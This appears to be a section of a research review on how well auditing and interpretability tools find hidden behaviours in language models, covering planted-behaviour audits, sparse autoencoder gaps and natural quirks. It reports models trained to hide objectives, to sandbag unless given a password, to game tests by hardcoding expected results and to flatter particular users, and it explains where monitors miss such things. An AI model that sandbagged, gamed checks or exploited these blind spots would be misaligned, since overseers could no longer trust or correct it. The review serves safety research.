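Harmful behavior could also fall in the gaps without anyone intending it. Tools for interpreting models are trained mostly on typical text, so they tend to miss what is rare. Ordinary testing removes harmful behavior that appears often, so what remains also tends to be rare. If this is right, h could be much larger than e even for a model that has no tendency to deceive and no attackers.

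### Audits of planted behaviors

To find out what auditors miss, researchers plant a behavior in a model and ask people or AI agents who don't know what it is to find it. In an early audit of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting the system that rewarded its answers, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

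Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

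The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with ordinary questioning alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. The tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity had mixed results:

- On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent.
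- On models that had learned from conversations, with the same training against confession, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a user asked about specific laws. An agent using only ordinary questions discovered this in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight when it could also see the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activity. These features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

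Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. Most of them showed only the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, which are unlikely to trigger a behavior that depends on who the user is. The agent found the behavior by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated people from different companies. This raised the success rate to 14 or 15 attempts out of 16.

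The missed favoritism fits the argument that harmful behavior can fall in gaps, since it depended on inputs that the tools had not examined. But gaps don't account for every miss. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, which were the relevant clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Extending the explanation to more inputs would not have corrected that mistake.

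Taylor and colleagues set auditors a harder task, in which some of the models were harmless. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming. They classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Probes of internal activity flagged one of the underperforming models on many tests but also raised false alarms, and the auditors had trouble deciding when to trust them.

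In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The same training sometimes improved a harmless model too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. But a developer who wants to remove hidden underperformance can apply the training to every model, without knowing which ones underperform or explaining their behavior. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and one team of auditors across the practice and final games, and they don't estimate how often such audits would fail.

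Tools that translate activity into words have done better on some planted behaviors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders outperformed other agents at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested such tools on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Where the surrounding text was identical for all the models, the tool named a model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another model's at no more than 2.8 percent. Because the text was the same, the tool must have gotten the word from the activations.

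A deliberately hidden word is a convenient target because the experimenters know what counts as success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews methods for detecting several kinds of unusual behavior and concludes that researchers must know which behavior to look for to use them. Most of the methods also need labeled examples of it. Such a method can completely cover the behavior it is meant to detect without covering a danger that nobody has thought of.

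### From planted behaviors to natural ones

A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines when discussing military subjects. They trained these quirks into small language models in seven ways, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

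Szablewski and colleagues then trained further models to imitate the outputs of the first group. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3 percent in the imitators. The rate was 10.8 percent in models that acquired the quirk during a normal stage of training, in which they learned which of two answers people prefer. The researchers suggest that the data usually used to train quirks directly has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that make the quirk easy to detect.

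Nobody had trained the imitators to hide anything, yet their quirks were harder to detect than equally strong ones in other models. This is evidence that tools can fail to find an unwanted behavior even without any pressure to conceal it. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the percentages may not apply to deception in a large model. The best results also generally required comparing each model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a real system may not have.

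Finding a behavior is also different from predicting when it will occur. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts listed in every input, such as whether logging was on and how strict the oversight was. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool for models that had learned to explain their true rule. When models gave no explanation or a false one, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that such tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input, rather than which facts determined the decision. Such a tool may describe every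 input in detail and still leave the decision underdetermined.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found the same weakness with behaviors that nobody had planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected responses and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program in which a function picks a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it said the function returned 2 to 9 for certain settings, when the correct range was 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one.

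Another AI then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behavior. Giving it activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders didn't improve its predictions, although all three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviors. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior. But the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

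The test measures whether tools help predict the effects of edits, not whether they help discover a hidden objective. Internal tools have provided leads about behavior that researchers did not plant. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an audit in which the tool described a model's cleanup after an exploit as an attempt to avoid detection. The paper also reports training the tool to make fewer unsupported claims. A lead that auditors confirm by other means is valuable evidence that a mechanism exists, even if the tool finds nothing on most other inputs.

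### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Auditors measure gaps indirectly, by what they fail to find. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can measure part of the gap directly, as the difference between a layer's activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This difference is called the remainder, or dark matter.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how this remainder changes as autoencoders grow. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, quote the formula they fitted for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For an autoencoder with d features, the share of the variation in activity that remains unexplained is

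0.186 + 2.708 / d^0.317

By this formula, an autoencoder with 16,000 features leaves about 31 percent unexplained, and one with a million leaves about 22 percent. Adding more features would never bring the unexplained share below 18.6 percent, although that figure extrapolates beyond the sizes anyone tested. Other kinds of autoencoder might do better.

Large autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same pieces of text poorly as small ones do. Engels and colleagues could also predict about half of the reconstruction error from the original activity with a linear formula, which suggests that the autoencoders were failing to learn some regular structure.

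Developers can shrink the gap in an area they care about by training autoencoders only on text from that area. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller remainder on such text than general ones did. It also reports that a smaller share of this remainder followed a linear pattern, so the parts left over are the hardest to explain.

Whether the remainder matters for safety depends on what it does. When Engels and colleagues put each half of the error into the model separately, the model's predictions got worse roughly in proportion to the size of the error. So on ordinary text, the part that no linear formula could predict was not unusually important for its size, though it was not negligible. Shi and colleagues describe another team's experiment on circuits built from readable features and error nodes. Removing the error nodes from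 the main stream of activity between layers severely disrupted the circuits.

An average over ordinary text can also hide a small component with a large effect. In an experiment summarized by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues split the activity that represents a concept into two components. One consisted of a few directions that strongly influence which words the model produces, and it typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation. When they swapped this component for the same component of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest. This shows that an autoencoder could explain more than 90 percent of a model's activity and still omit most of what determines an answer, although the experiment didn't test whether autoencoders miss the small component.

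Training autoencoders also creates gaps in particular places. The training penalizes using many features at once, which can stop a feature from activating on special cases of the concept it represents. Suppose one feature stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". Using both at full strength on the word "short" adds two units to the penalty. If the feature for "short" also carries the information about the first letter, the autoencoder can rebuild exactly the same activity with a penalty of one unit.

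Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. A feature that activated on most words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Removing the feature for "short" made the model much less likely to give the correct first letter. Shi and colleagues note that the tests on trained models covered only spelling. If the same thing happens with a feature for deception, a monitor based on that feature could miss a specific kind of deception that has its own feature. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, so nobody could detect the problem from the size of the remainder.

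Autoencoders also tend to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some of which appeared much more often than others. The autoencoders they trained on it explained 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The artificial data lacked the relationships between features found in real models, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, any method that rewards average accuracy would be expected to favor frequent features.

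These results make it unlikely that what autoencoders miss is representative of what models do, but they don't show that it is more harmful. Testing this would require estimating h directly, by comparing how often a model does harm in cases where an explanation makes a prediction and in cases where it makes none. Neither the audits nor the experiments on what autoencoders miss provide that comparison, because the audits recorded whether someone identified a behavior and the experiments mostly used ordinary text.
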